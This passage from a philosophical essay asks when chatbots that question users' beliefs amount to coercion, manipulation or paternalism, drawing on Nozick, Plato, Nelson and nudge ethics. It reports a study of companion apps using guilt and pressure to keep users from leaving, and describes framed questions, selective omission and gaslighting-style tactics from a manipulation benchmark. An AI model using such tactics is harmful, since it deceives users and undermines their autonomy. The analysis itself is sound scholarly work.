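The coercer here is the welfare office. Nozick's account requires someone who knowingly makes a threat to get compliance. It is doubtful whether a chatbot knows or intends anything, but the officials who set the condition do. Anderson also wants more attention paid to the coercer. He thinks Nozick's followers look too closely at the victim's options and too little at the power that lets some people enforce their demands on others. A welfare office has a great deal of that power over its applicants.

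A school grade is a harder case, because schools make grades depend on answers all the time and few people call an exam coercive. Suppose the woman's son can hand in his cookery coursework only through a chatbot, which won't accept it until he has discussed the ethics of eating meat. Wertheimer's treatment of plea bargains helps here. A prosecutor who tells a defendant to plead guilty or face a heavier charge may leave him no acceptable alternative, but isn't coercing him if the evidence supports that charge, because the prosecutor then has a right to bring it.

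Similarly, if ethics is part of the boy's course, the school may require him to discuss it, just as it may require an essay. If the course covers only cooking and the chatbot demands his personal convictions, the school is withholding a grade he has earned in order to get something it has no right to. He loses as much by refusing in either case, but on Wertheimer's account only the demand for his convictions is coercive.

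In *Coercive wage offers*, Zimmerman (1981) argues against using rights to decide whether an offer is coercive. He considers a worker who must choose between a badly paid job and starvation. Nozick denies that the employer coerces the worker, since employers act within their rights. Zimmerman replies that coercion is wrong because it undermines freedom, and a person can lose freedom even if someone else had a right to take it.

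Zimmerman's own test is whether the person making the offer closed off the better options. He imagines a factory owner who kidnaps a man, leaves him on an island and then offers him a miserable job there. Another owner on the island, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, makes the same offer. Zimmerman thinks the kidnapper coerces the man, while the other owner only exploits him. By this test, a school that stopped accepting coursework on paper so that pupils would have to face the chatbot's questions would be coercing them, even if it was entitled to stop accepting paper.

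Zimmerman and Wertheimer could still agree about whether the school should do it. People who define coercion without reference to rights can say that it is sometimes justified, as many think it is when the state collects taxes. The definition still matters because coercing pupils requires a good reason, and a school that denies it is coercing them may feel that it needs none.

All of these threats can make someone answer, but they can't make her reflect. John Locke argued in 1689 that rulers cannot impose a religion by force, because people can't change their beliefs to avoid a penalty. The applicant at the welfare office can write whatever she thinks will give her access to the form. Being made to answer might still start her thinking, but experiments would have to show whether it does.

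### Pressure without a threat

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates questions Callicles, an ambitious Athenian, about pleasure and self-restraint. Callicles says he is agreeing only to finish the argument and to oblige Gorgias, a famous teacher of rhetoric who is listening. When his answers lead to the conclusion that restraint is better for the soul than licence, he tells Socrates to ask someone else.

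Socrates doesn't let Callicles go easily. He says that Callicles can't endure a kindness done to him, and that it is wrong to leave even a story unfinished, "without its head." In Lamb's translation, Callicles replies, "How overbearing you are, Socrates!" Plato's word is *biaios*, which comes from the Greek noun for force and could also fairly be translated as "violent."

Although nobody has threatened Callicles, he stays in the conversation because of the audience, his wish to please Gorgias, and the suggestion that anyone who stops is too weak to bear correction. Shame has already affected the conversation. Polus, a younger admirer of Gorgias, claimed that Gorgias had made one admission only out of shame, and Callicles then said the same about Polus.

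In Socrates' defence, he tells the others that they can drop the argument and go home if they would rather not finish it. Gorgias wants to hear the rest, so Socrates carries on by answering his own questions. Callicles later starts answering again, and admits that Socrates somehow seems to be right but that, like most people, he isn't quite convinced. Scholars generally conclude that the elenchus doesn't work on someone who refuses to cooperate. Kaiser (2017), in *Argumentativ überwunden, aber nicht überzeugt?*, argues on the contrary that Socrates does shake Callicles' beliefs, which would mean that the pressure affected what Callicles thought as well as what he said.

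Socrates talks about what the people he questions were "compelled to admit", and says that reasons of steel and adamant hold his conclusions in place. This kind of compulsion differs from a threat. Someone who accepts the premises of a valid argument can't consistently reject its conclusion, but the argument gives her a reason to believe it, while a threat only gives her a reason to say she believes it. Callicles was under pressure both from the arguments and from the audience listening to them.

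The German philosopher Leonard Nelson thought teachers should compel their students in roughly this way. In *The Socratic Method*, a lecture given in Göttingen in 1922, Nelson (1929) grants that an ordinary lecture can tempt students to think for themselves. But he says this temptation becomes an "irresistible compulsion" only if students are under persistent pressure to speak their minds, meet every counter-question and give reasons for every assertion. He calls this the "art of forcing minds to freedom".

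Nelson saw that education seems paradoxical if it aims to produce people who judge for themselves, because it must use an outside influence to free them from outside influences. His solution was to distinguish stimulating a mind from giving it a judgement to accept. He therefore pushed his students hard on how they argued but refused to tell them what to conclude. He never said yes or no to an answer, and he left the philosophical questions to the students. He asked questions such as "Do you still know what you said a few moments ago?", and noticed that simpler questions flustered the students more. The students in one of his seminars spent a semester discussing whether it is stupid to act morally, and agreed only that it was a bad question.

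Nelson's treatment of his students sounds rather frightening, but he wanted them to know in detail what he would demand, and they took part under what he called a working agreement. The woman with the lamb has made no such agreement. A chatbot that treated her as Nelson treated his students and ignored her requests to stop would be bullying her.

Some people would call questioning by a chatbot gentle coercion, arguing that persistence, embarrassment and authority can compel a person as surely as a threat can. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* of the "moral coercion of public opinion". Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment gives the idea stronger support. An experimenter told 40 men to give another man what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks, and when they hesitated, he said that the experiment required them to continue. He made no threats, and the men could keep their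 payment if they left, but 26 of them went up to the highest shock.

The objection is that this stretches the word "coercion". If discomfort were enough, anyone who accepted a dinner invitation out of politeness would have been coerced. Calling something coercion also has moral consequences. A promise made at gunpoint isn't binding, but a promise to babysit is still binding if a friend nagged you into it. Similarly, few people would excuse Milgram's subjects as fully as they would excuse someone with a gun to their head. On this view, a chatbot that won't drop its question wrongs the user by badgering them, or perhaps by manipulating them, but not by coercing them.

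The objection seems right about most cases, but it doesn't show that social losses never count. Losing a friend can be worse than losing a wallet, so if refusing to answer would end a friendship, that threat might leave someone no acceptable alternative. It therefore matters how much people lose by walking away from a chatbot.

### What it costs to say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when users try to leave companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. People often say goodbye to these chatbots, especially after long conversations, and the goodbye signals to the app that they are about to leave.

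The researchers tested six popular apps with 200 conversations each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving. The rate ranged from 13.5% in Chai to 59% in PolyBuzz. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never used such tactics, so companies can evidently avoid them. About a fifth of the manipulative replies pressured the user with questions.

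De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect on people by having 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes to a chatbot named Jessie and then send a goodbye. Jessie answered with one of six replies, five of them modelled on the apps' tactics. A prominent button for ending the conversation appeared with the reply, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Average messages sent |
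|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Guilt: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Demanding a response: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Curiosity: "I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

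Of these replies, the demand for a response is the closest to a chatbot that keeps questioning people after they decline to answer. People stayed 39 seconds longer after it than after the friendly goodbye. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed after any of the replies. Curiosity explained it when Jessie had one more thing to say. Anger led people to send more messages but not to stay much longer.

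The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant had written at least one more message. In about three quarters of them, the participant said again that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. Some of what looks like extra engagement was therefore participants trying to leave. Politeness towards a persistent chatbot gives it more chances to ask again.

De Freitas and colleagues suggest that regulators should ask when emotional influence becomes "behavioral compulsion". These conversations fall far short of coercion on any of the philosophers' accounts. The exit button was in view, and leaving took participants under two minutes on average and perhaps caused them a little embarrassment. Even the chatbot that pretended to grab them could not hold them, as one participant pointed out to it.

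But the participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. In a further experiment, 5 minutes of conversation worked as well as 15, but it tested only the appeal to curiosity, which doesn't depend on affection. Many real users are much more attached. Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025) reports that De Freitas found in an earlier study that about half of the users of Replika, one of the six apps, were in romantic relationships with their companions. When Replika removed its erotic role-play, users reacted with something like grief.

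A company could use that attachment to make a real threat. Suppose the woman with the lamb has had a companion of this kind for two years, and it tells her that it can't stay close to someone who won't say what she owes to animals. The companion is threatening to withdraw in order to make her answer. Losing it would leave her worse off than she expected to be, and she can't replace it as easily as a recipe. If she answers for fear of losing it, the company has coerced her by Nozick's test.

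## When does guided questioning become manipulation?

A companion chatbot's threat to withdraw works only if the woman knows about it. Most other ways of pushing her towards an answer work as well, or better, if she doesn't notice them. The chatbot can choose a word that makes one answer easier, wait for a day when she is missing her dog, or leave out a fact that supports her side. None of this removes her options, so it can't be coercion, but it may well be manipulation.

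In 2024, Francisco Lara, who developed SocrAI, and Blanca Rodríguez-López asked whether SocrAI could nudge its users to reason better without manipulating them. They concluded that it could use most of the nudges they considered, but they rejected phrasing questions so that the user starts to doubt, though this might seem ideal for a Socratic questioner.

### Nudges that steer, prompt and inform

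Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, automatic kind and a slow, deliberate kind. Automatic thinking relies on mental shortcuts, such as taking the nearest food or believing what most people believe. These shortcuts save effort but sometimes lead to mistakes. Lara and Rodríguez-López sort nudges by what they do with these shortcuts.

| What the nudge does | Everyday example | How SocrAI might do it |
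|---|---|---|
| Uses a shortcut to steer people | A cafeteria hands out smaller plates so that people eat less | Phrase a question so that the user feels less sure |
| Uses a shortcut to make people reflect | A picture of a fly in a urinal catches the eye, and men take more care | Remind the user of an earlier statement that conflicts with the present one |
| Informs people | A lender gives borrowers a few days to think before they sign | Show a red light when the user is too tired to think well |

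Lara and Rodríguez-López reject the common criticism that steering nudges damage autonomy by bypassing reflection. They argue that someone who always takes the nearest food is just as autonomous when a manager has put fruit there as when it ended up there by chance. They think the real danger is manipulation, which has three signs: the influence serves aims alien to the person, isn't transparent, or is hard to resist.

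Aims that are not the user's own include a company's profits and other people's moral principles. Lara and Rodríguez-López therefore reject two earlier proposals for robots that nudge people. Jason Borenstein and Ronald Arkin suggested that a companion robot could smile when children share their toys and look disappointed when a child refuses. This would teach them to dislike inequality, in line with John Rawls's principle that inequalities are fair only if they benefit everyone, especially the worst off. Michał Klincewicz proposed robots that train people in ancient Stoic habits, such as asking what is under their control, reviewing the day and imagining the loss of things they value. Lara and Rodríguez-López reply that both designs impose a view of life the user may not share, and that a good Stoic might become calmer without making better moral decisions.

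In 2021, Lara viewed Klincewicz's proposal more favorably, thinking that such robots might even improve autonomy by removing worries that hinder reflection. He has evidently adopted a stricter standard since then. SocrAI is supposed to meet that standard because it judges only how people reason, though critics can question whether this makes its aims neutral.

Transparency is harder to define. Thaler and Sunstein proposed that governments should use only those nudges that they would be willing to defend in public. Lara and Rodríguez-López counter with the example of a government that announces it will use subliminal messages to make people brush their teeth. The government could easily defend the policy, but nobody could check when the messages were running or whether they had begun to promote something else. Complete openness would be too strict a requirement, because many steering nudges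 stop working once people realize how they work. Lara and Rodríguez-López therefore require only that the user be able to work out, without much effort, what the nudge is for and how it works.

A nudge is easy to resist if the person can notice the pressure and restrain the tendency the nudge exploits; being free to refuse in theory isn't enough.

In practice, Lara and Rodríguez-López don't require all three marks of manipulation. They write as if alien aims and a lack of transparency were both essential, but they also condemn framed questions that serve SocrAI's own supposedly neutral aims.

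### Why noticing later is too late

Suppose SocrAI reminds the cook that she called her neighbour cruel for kicking his dog, and asks how that fits with eating lamb. She can see at once that the reminder is meant to make her compare the two judgements, which is why Lara and Rodríguez-López accept reminders of this kind.

Now suppose it asks, "What have you overlooked about the lamb?" This question presupposes that she has overlooked something, while asking whether she had overlooked anything would not. Most people wouldn't notice the difference in wording. She will start looking for her mistake, and if she can't find one, she may feel less sure of herself. Lara and Rodríguez-López call this kind of framing manipulation and, to some extent, deception, even though SocrAI would use it to encourage an open mind.

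The cook might notice the trick ten minutes later, but the paper gives two reasons why that doesn't help. The conversation has moved on from the answer that the framing produced, and the argument might have gone differently if she had known. She has also lost her chance to object at the time, for example by asking whether the wording served good reasoning or some other purpose, which works against the aim of training her to examine arguments.

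They compare the cook to a driver who brakes because painted road markings make the car seem faster than it is, and who understands the illusion only afterward. The comparison is awkward because they already used very similar markings as an example of a nudge that makes people reflect. If the driver's reflection after braking makes the markings acceptable, the cook's reflection after answering should also help justify the questions she was asked.

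Their stricter verdict is probably right for conversations. The chatbot could explain its framing at the end and invite the cook to answer again, but that might not remove the doubt. In Loftus and Palmer's experiment, a single verb in a question still affected people's answers a week later, although nobody had warned them about it.

Sunstein argues that nobody can avoid framing a choice, and this argument could be used to defend framing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a surgeon who can tell a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree to the operation if they hear the survival rate. But even a surgeon who gives both figures can order them for clarity or to get consent. A chatbot has the same choice, and Lara and Rodríguez-López object to wording chosen for the doubt it will cause.

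The user sees only the question, and the same question could come from either motive. She can ask the chatbot whether it is manipulating her, but then she has to trust the answer. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents an interface for exposing chatbots' manipulative tactics, gives the example of a user who asked about manipulation, was reassured, and replied, "Interesting, I am not sure I believe you." A warning shown alongside a framed question would satisfy Lara and Rodríguez-López better than a later admission, if the software could recognise the framing.

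### The wish to look consistent

Reminders can be manipulative. Lara and Rodríguez-López want SocrAI to take advantage of people's wish to appear consistent, both to themselves and to others. It would record what users said and bring it up when they clung to a belief against the evidence. It would also remind them of commitments they had become too lazy or weak-willed to keep.

Some of this pressure is fair. If the cook holds two beliefs that can't both be true, she has a reason to give one of them up, whether or not anyone is watching. But suppose she told the chatbot in March that she would never eat lamb again, and in June she asks it for a recipe. She may have changed her mind, which isn't illogical. If the chatbot reminds her of what she said, it may make her feel caught out and steer her when it was meant to make her reflect. She might drop the recipe to save face or invent a principle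 that covers both statements.

The wording of the reminder therefore matters a lot. The chatbot could say, "In March you said you had given up lamb. Have you changed your mind, or is this an exception?" That gives her the facts and lets her take back the old statement without embarrassment. If the chatbot said "I thought you kept your promises" instead, it would mostly make her ashamed.

The reminder also has to be accurate. A chatbot that once restated her remark about the dog as "causing suffering to animals is wrong" might later present this as something she said. If she objects, it might suggest that she has forgotten. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulation by language models in long conversations, includes among its 15 strategies covert wording that implies users have misremembered or exaggerated, so that they begin to doubt their own memory. The chatbot could avoid the problem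 by quoting her exact words with the date. It should also quote the remarks that support her present view, because quoting only her kind words about animals would steer her even if every quotation were accurate.

Lara and Rodríguez-López admit that some people will find these nudges hard to resist because they care more about consistency than others do. They say that designers would first have to study the user's psychology and adjust the nudges accordingly. They raise this problem only about motivation, where SocrAI reminds people of their commitments, but reminders of conflicting beliefs also rely on people's wish to be consistent. Their solution is also risky, because a company that knows which users can't bear to look inconsistent could use that knowledge to pressure them rather than go easy on them.

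### Letting a mistake run

In 2021, Lara suggested that SocrAI might learn from experience that it can make users more precise by continuing their arguments to the end, inaccuracies included, and that this might work better than pointing the inaccuracies out. He saw no problem with this tactic.

Suppose the cook says that eating lamb is fine because it is natural. SocrAI could ask her what she means by "natural". Or it could accept the word for now and ask whether everything natural is fine. If she says yes, it could mention that ewes sometimes abandon a weak lamb, and ask whether people may abandon a weak baby. She would presumably say no, and see for herself that "natural" can't justify as much as she thought.

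By the standards of 2024, the tactic has a respectable aim and the cook can stop whenever she likes, but it isn't transparent. She learns only at the end that the chatbot had already found a fault in her first answer. Lara and Rodríguez-López consider that too late in the case of framing.

Keeping quiet about a user's mistake is still easier to defend than asking a framed question. The user made the mistake herself and is meant to discover it, whereas framing works best if she never notices it. Teachers often let pupils follow a wrong idea until it fails, as Socrates did when he let the slave boy guess the side of the square.

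However, the tactic works only if the user reaches the end of the dialogue. If the cook closes the window halfway through, she may leave thinking that a well-informed chatbot found nothing wrong with her argument. The chatbot could prevent this by telling users at the start that its silence doesn't mean agreement. Nelson's students knew that he would never say yes or no to an answer. Lara wanted users to be able to pause the dialogue and ask where SocrAI's data came from and how authoritative the source was. They could also use the pause to ask whether SocrAI had noticed a mistake in their argument.

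The tactic itself is more convincing than Lara's reason for not worrying, which was that a system that seeks only better arguments won't learn to do anything wrong. Subtly framed questions, which Lara was calling manipulative three years later, might also get people to argue more carefully, and a system that learned from results could discover them by itself.

### Hidden influence

SocrAI at least has openly stated aims. Suppose instead that a company builds a recipe chatbot to reduce meat eating but doesn't tell users about this aim. When the woman asks for a roast lamb recipe, the chatbot gives her one, then asks plainly what she thinks she owes to animals. The company's aim is alien to her unless she happens to share it, and she can't easily discover it. Lara and Rodríguez-López would probably call this manipulation, even though she can ignore the question.

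Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. On their account, a manipulator deliberately influences someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how she decides, in a way she isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Persuasion and coercion, by contrast, happen in the open. People who discover they have been manipulated feel played. Susser and colleagues don't consider nutrition labels manipulative, because the labels help people slow down and think. They find it plausible that a cafeteria manipulates its customers when it puts healthy food at eye level, but add that a greater benefit might justify this.

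The recipe chatbot falls between the label and the cafeteria. The woman doesn't know the purpose of the question, but she can see the question, and it invites her to think. It doesn't obviously exploit any weakness, but it clearly would if the chatbot used its record of her grief for her dog to choose when to ask it. Susser and colleagues worry about this because digital services collect information about people's fears and moods and can adapt to it while people are using them. Other philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, including Radim Belohrad, require only that the manipulator's intentions be hidden. By that standard, the question is manipulative even without that timing.

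The main objection to all these views is that some manipulation isn't hidden. When a teenager nags for a new phone, the parents know what the teenager wants. The companion chatbot in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment concealed very little when it said "Please don't leave, I need you!", and people stayed longer anyway. Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt trips are usually failed attempts at hidden ones, because people can allow for an influence they know about. That is sometimes true, but plenty of people recognise a guilt trip and still give in to it.

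*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that people can remain fully autonomous while someone manipulates them, so researchers would have to test whether manipulative technology makes people less autonomous. If this is right, Lara and Rodríguez-López also need more evidence, since they treat manipulation as the main way a nudge threatens autonomy.

### Faulty influence

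In 1996 Robert Noggle, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on manipulation, proposed that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for those states. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the decision. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers Noggle's account the most significant recent attempt to clarify the concept.

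As Werner's title suggests, whether an influence is manipulative on this account depends on the influencer's own view. Suppose the recipe chatbot asks, "Don't you feel sorry for the lamb?" If the company believes that lambs deserve pity, it isn't manipulating the user, because it is trying to produce an emotion it considers fitting. A seller of meat substitutes who used the same words but privately thought such pity silly would be manipulating the user.

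Other philosophers, such as Jason Hanna, judge manipulation by whether the emotion really is faulty, whatever the influencer thinks. This standard doesn't excuse fanatics who believe in their own guilt trips. But it means nobody can tell whether the chatbot is manipulating the woman without first deciding whether the lamb deserves her pity, which is part of what the two are supposed to be discussing.

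The company's secrecy matters less on this account than on the hidden-influence view. It counts if the company intends to leave her with a false belief, such as that it has no stake in what she eats. Noggle's account also seems to permit some of the framed questions that Lara and Rodríguez-López forbid. If the cook is far too sure of herself, a question that makes her suitably unsure corrects a fault rather than creating one. Massimo Renzo offers an explanation of what might still be wrong with the question. He thinks people can also manipulate someone into doing what she has reason to do, but for the wrong reason. The cook should doubt her view because of something she has learnt about sheep or her own argument, but she doubts it only because of how the question was worded.

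Noggle's 2025 book extends the account to nagging and other kinds of pressure. He argues that people who give in to such pressure act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. In a rival book published the same year, Shlomo Cohen denies that manipulation has a strict definition. He thinks an influence is more manipulative the more closely it resembles operating a person like a machine. In *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, De Marco and Davies introduce a debate between Noggle and Cohen, so the definition is far from settled.

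Chatbots raise a further problem because most of these accounts assume that a manipulator intends something. Suppose the company tells an AI system to reduce meat eating without saying how. The system tries thousands of questions and keeps the ones that work. Many of these make people feel guilty, though nobody at the company chose to use guilt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several responses. Philosophers could drop the requirement of intention, deny that this is manipulation, or say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense.

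Michael Klenk's proposal fits this case best. He holds that people manipulate others when they influence them without caring whether the method shows them reasons. A company that measured how much lamb its users cooked, but never checked why some had stopped, would be manipulating them by this definition, even if it had never thought of making them feel guilty.

### Manipulating someone with good reasons

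Breakey (2023) argues in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* that someone can also manipulate with true statements and sound arguments. In his example, Anna, who is firmly pro-choice, is discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would probably count against her position, but she doesn't mention them because she thinks they would mislead him.

Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and gives five conditions for it:

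1. The persuader is trying to convince someone of a claim.
2. She sincerely believes that the claim is true and justified.
3. She knows of something true that the other person might take as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately leaves this out because it might mislead him.
5. He has no compelling reason to expect her to do so.

The recipe chatbot could meet all five if we treat the company as the persuader. Suppose the company sincerely believes people should eat less meat. The chatbot questions the woman about sheep's suffering and methane emissions and gives her accurate figures. It never mentions that many sheep graze on hills where crops won't grow, because she might take this as a reason to cook the lamb. She reasons well from what she has, but the company has selected the evidence so that she will reach its conclusion. A chatbot that only asked questions could do much the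 same by avoiding any that would make her think about where sheep graze.

Breakey doesn't expect anyone to mention everything. People may put their best arguments first and, if time is short, leave out the objections. Lack of time is no excuse in a long discussion or a series of them, so it doesn't excuse a chatbot that talks to the woman every week. Leaving things out is also more acceptable when people expect it. Jurors know that the rules keep some evidence from them, and customers expect a salesman to praise his cars. Someone using an app called Eat Less Meat would have fair warning that it was one-sided, unlike someone using an ordinary recipe app.

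Breakey observes that persuaders are more convincing when they present themselves as frank and well informed. A chatbot that only asks questions has a further advantage, because it doesn't seem to be arguing for anything.

He thinks rational manipulation wrongs people in three ways. The woman hasn't consented to a one-sided conversation. The company has treated her reasoning as something to work around, instead of giving her the facts and debating what they prove. And it has taken over part of a decision that is hers to make. Her new belief is also fragile, because she hasn't heard the case against it. She may abandon it when somebody tells her about the hills, and then trust the chatbot less.

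Breakey doesn't think the method is excusable just because she could have looked up the other side herself. She doesn't know what she doesn't know, he argues, and lying is wrong even when the victim could have checked. He allows that the importance of true beliefs might excuse the method in rare emergencies, but denies that good results ordinarily justify it. Children are different, because they have less autonomy to respect and their teachers are preparing them to judge for themselves.

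By Breakey's standard, one of the nudges that Lara and Rodríguez-López recommend looks manipulative. To give users confidence, SocrAI would compare their progress with other people's and report the result when it was favourable. If it left out unfavourable results so that users went on believing they could improve, it would be withholding true information to protect a belief. Lara and Rodríguez-López regard the nudge as basically informative. An astute user would guess that the comparisons were meant to encourage her, but she might not guess that SocrAI had left out the unfavourable ones.

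The company could answer many of these objections by telling users that it built the chatbot to reduce meat eating. The woman would then know to look elsewhere for the case for eating lamb, which would satisfy Breakey, and the chatbot's purpose would no longer be hidden from her. Noggle could still object if its questions made her feel guiltier than she should, since a guilt trip can do that even when she expects it.

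People can also be manipulated into pursuing their own aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into staying away may be supporting her autonomous choice, but an honest way of doing so would still be better. If the woman with the lamb asked the chatbot that morning to challenge her whenever she planned to cook meat, it can easily do so honestly by reminding her of that request and then asking its question openly.

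## Is it paternalistic to make people examine beliefs they did not ask to examine?

A chatbot can be honest about its purpose and fair in its wording and still leave a user feeling patronised. Suppose the company behind the recipe chatbot says openly that it wants people to think more about what they eat, and the chatbot kindly asks the woman with the lamb what she thinks she owes to animals. She may have thought about this for thirty years and be annoyed that somebody seems to have assumed she hadn't.

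Many philosophers would say that a chatbot is not being paternalistic when it questions a user's beliefs. Cholbi (2016) points out that John Stuart Mill, the classic opponent of paternalism, ruled out compulsion and control but allowed people to reason with others, persuade them and even entreat them. On this view, paternalism bypasses a person's judgement, while offering her reasons relies on it. Asking a question seems even less paternalistic, because it lets her find the reasons herself.

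Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, goes further and argues that it can be paternalistic not to argue with someone. In his example, David is on his way to give a lecture about vaccine misinformation when he gets talking to Rebecca, a pregnant waitress who plans to refuse all vaccines for her child. David has the evidence ready, but he decides she is a lost cause and keeps it to himself. Galley thinks David should have assumed she had made a mistake, as anyone might, rather than that she couldn't follow the argument.

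"Paternalistic" is an odd word here, since David isn't trying to do Rebecca any good. Galley relies on a broad definition from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, who thinks it is paternalistic to take over anything another person should control, whether or not it concerns that person's welfare. Whatever the right word is, David has insulted Rebecca. A company would insult its users in the same way if its chatbot discussed ethics with graduates but not with anyone else because they might not cope.

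### Peter and Claire

In "Rational Persuasion as Paternalism" (2014), George Tsai argued against the common view. In his main example, Claire has just been admitted to several law schools and philosophy doctoral programmes. Her father, Peter, thinks philosophy would be a serious mistake and doubts that she will consider everything she should. That same evening he gives her income statistics, placement data, labour market forecasts and testimonials about how both professions treat women. He is open about what he wants. Claire has another month to decide, and nothing she says will change his mind.

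Tsai argues that giving someone reasons is paternalistic if the persuader acts out of distrust of her ability to gather and weigh evidence about her own good, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on her deliberation so that she can't deal with the reasons independently. Peter does all three. He has made it harder for Claire to find the considerations herself and reach a decision that is fully her own, even though law may well be the better choice.

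Part of the trouble is that Peter is Claire's father, so she now has to weigh his wishes along with the salaries. McKenna (2025) discusses this point in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion* and adds the example of a doctor who argues at length for a device that would help a patient with a chronic condition. The arguments are good, but the doctor has never lived with the condition and can say little about the device's drawbacks. He also controls which treatments the patient can get, which makes his arguments harder to resist than the same arguments in a leaflet.

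Galley replies that distrust, its expression and intrusion all come in degrees. People don't try to persuade someone they fully trust to get the matter right, so all persuasion involves some distrust. Peter could have suspected only that Claire had missed a particular statistic, presented it tentatively, told her the decision was hers, and been willing to learn from her. These are fair criticisms of Peter, but they don't refute Tsai, who claimed only that giving good reasons is sometimes paternalistic.

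### From reasons to questions

Peter might do better if he only asked questions, depending on which ones. "Have you looked at what philosophers earn?" makes the same point as his income statistics and, if anything, conveys more distrust, because it implies that she hasn't looked. "What have you looked at so far?" lets her answer more freely, and he might learn something from what she says. But if he asks it on the evening the offers arrive, she may still feel that he is checking whether she has done her research.

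He could also ask what she wants from her working life, without preferring either career. An open question from someone who has no favourite answer needn't express distrust. It also lets Claire look for reasons herself, and Tsai's main concern was that she should be able to do so. This is the strongest argument for a Socratic machine such as SocrAI, which Lara and del Valle have defended against the charge of paternalism.

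The intrusion is harder to remove. Even with the most open question, Peter chooses what Claire thinks about and when. She may have planned to think first about which city she wants to live in, or not to think about any of it until the weekend. Leaving out arguments also doesn't keep a question from being persuasion if the questioner hopes for a particular answer. Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, counts "encouraging reflection on reasons" as persuasion if the aim is to change someone's beliefs significantly.

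In *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships*, Tsai observes that people resent paternalistic governments mainly for limiting their choices, and paternalistic friends and relatives mainly for doubting their competence. An official who says that Americans should save more money doesn't insult anyone in particular, but a mother-in-law who tells you to save more probably insults you. The recipe chatbot resembles both a government and a relative, because it carries out a company's policy but talks to one woman about tonight's dinner. If it questions everyone who wants a meat recipe, she can dismiss the question as policy. If it picks out users whose earlier conversations suggest that they don't reflect much, the question implies doubt about her competence.

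Tsai also argues that a close relationship can excuse paternalism. Someone who hides a friend's cigarettes may do nothing wrong, although a stranger who hid them would. Friends share a history, know and trust each other, and are vulnerable to each other. Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful rational persuasion online*, similarly argue that you have the standing to urge your spouse to exercise more, but it may not be your place to urge an acquaintance. A recipe chatbot's relationship with its user is at most like that of an acquaintance. A companion app may have stored two years of a user's confidences, but she knows very little about the company that stores them, and receiving them does not make the company vulnerable to her.

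### Her will and her inquiry

In *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a comment on Tsai's article, Davis (2017) agrees that giving someone reasons can be objectionably paternalistic. He reads Tsai as saying that such paternalism is wrong because it undermines the value of the person's life, but he argues that it is wrong because it goes against her will.

The two explanations lead to different conclusions if we change what Claire wants. Suppose she knows she avoids thinking about money and has asked her father, Peter, to bring every figure he can find. He distrusts her as much as before and gives her the same pile of statistics. On Davis's explanation, she has little to complain about, but Tsai could still say that Peter's distrust insults her. Now suppose she has told him she doesn't want to discuss it, and he asks one tactful question with complete confidence in her judgement.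 Davis can say what is wrong with that, but Tsai can't easily, because Peter shows no distrust.

Davis's view would be easier to build into a chatbot. Software can't reliably predict which questions a particular user will find condescending, but it can recognise "I don't want to talk about this." But most users have neither invited nor refused a question. The woman who wanted a recipe, for example, had no wishes about a question she didn't expect.

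In *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic, it must be epistemic paternalism, which is roughly interfering with someone's inquiry to improve her beliefs, for example by making them truer or better supported. Bondy also argues that Peter falls short of the ideal of rational persuasion, so Tsai's example doesn't show that persuasion at its best is disrespectful. Peter's most obvious shortcoming is that he refuses to listen, and a chatbot that kept asking the same questions whatever the user said would share it.

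Philosophers first used "epistemic paternalism" for withholding evidence, as a judge does when she keeps misleading evidence from a jury. Jackson, in *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, shows that giving people evidence can also qualify. Someone who tells you how a film ends gives you a true belief you didn't want, and so, more seriously, does a doctor who tells a patient about a condition she asked not to hear about. Jackson leans towards a definition that requires the interference to be intentional, significant, without consent and for the person's epistemic good. "Significant" is meant to exclude cases such as a neighbour who tells you more about his children than you wanted to know, though Jackson admits that the word is vague. A chatbot that puts one question under a recipe interferes about as little as the neighbour does, but one that asks ten questions before giving the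 recipe interferes much more.

Jackson doubts that many people interfere for purely epistemic reasons. The judge wants the jurors to believe the truth largely so that they convict the guilty and free the innocent. The company's motives matter too. If it wants its users to reason better for their own sake, its questions may be epistemic paternalism. If it wants to protect sheep, it isn't acting for the woman's good, and she should call its questions campaigning, though she might find them just as unwelcome.

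### Asking permission to argue

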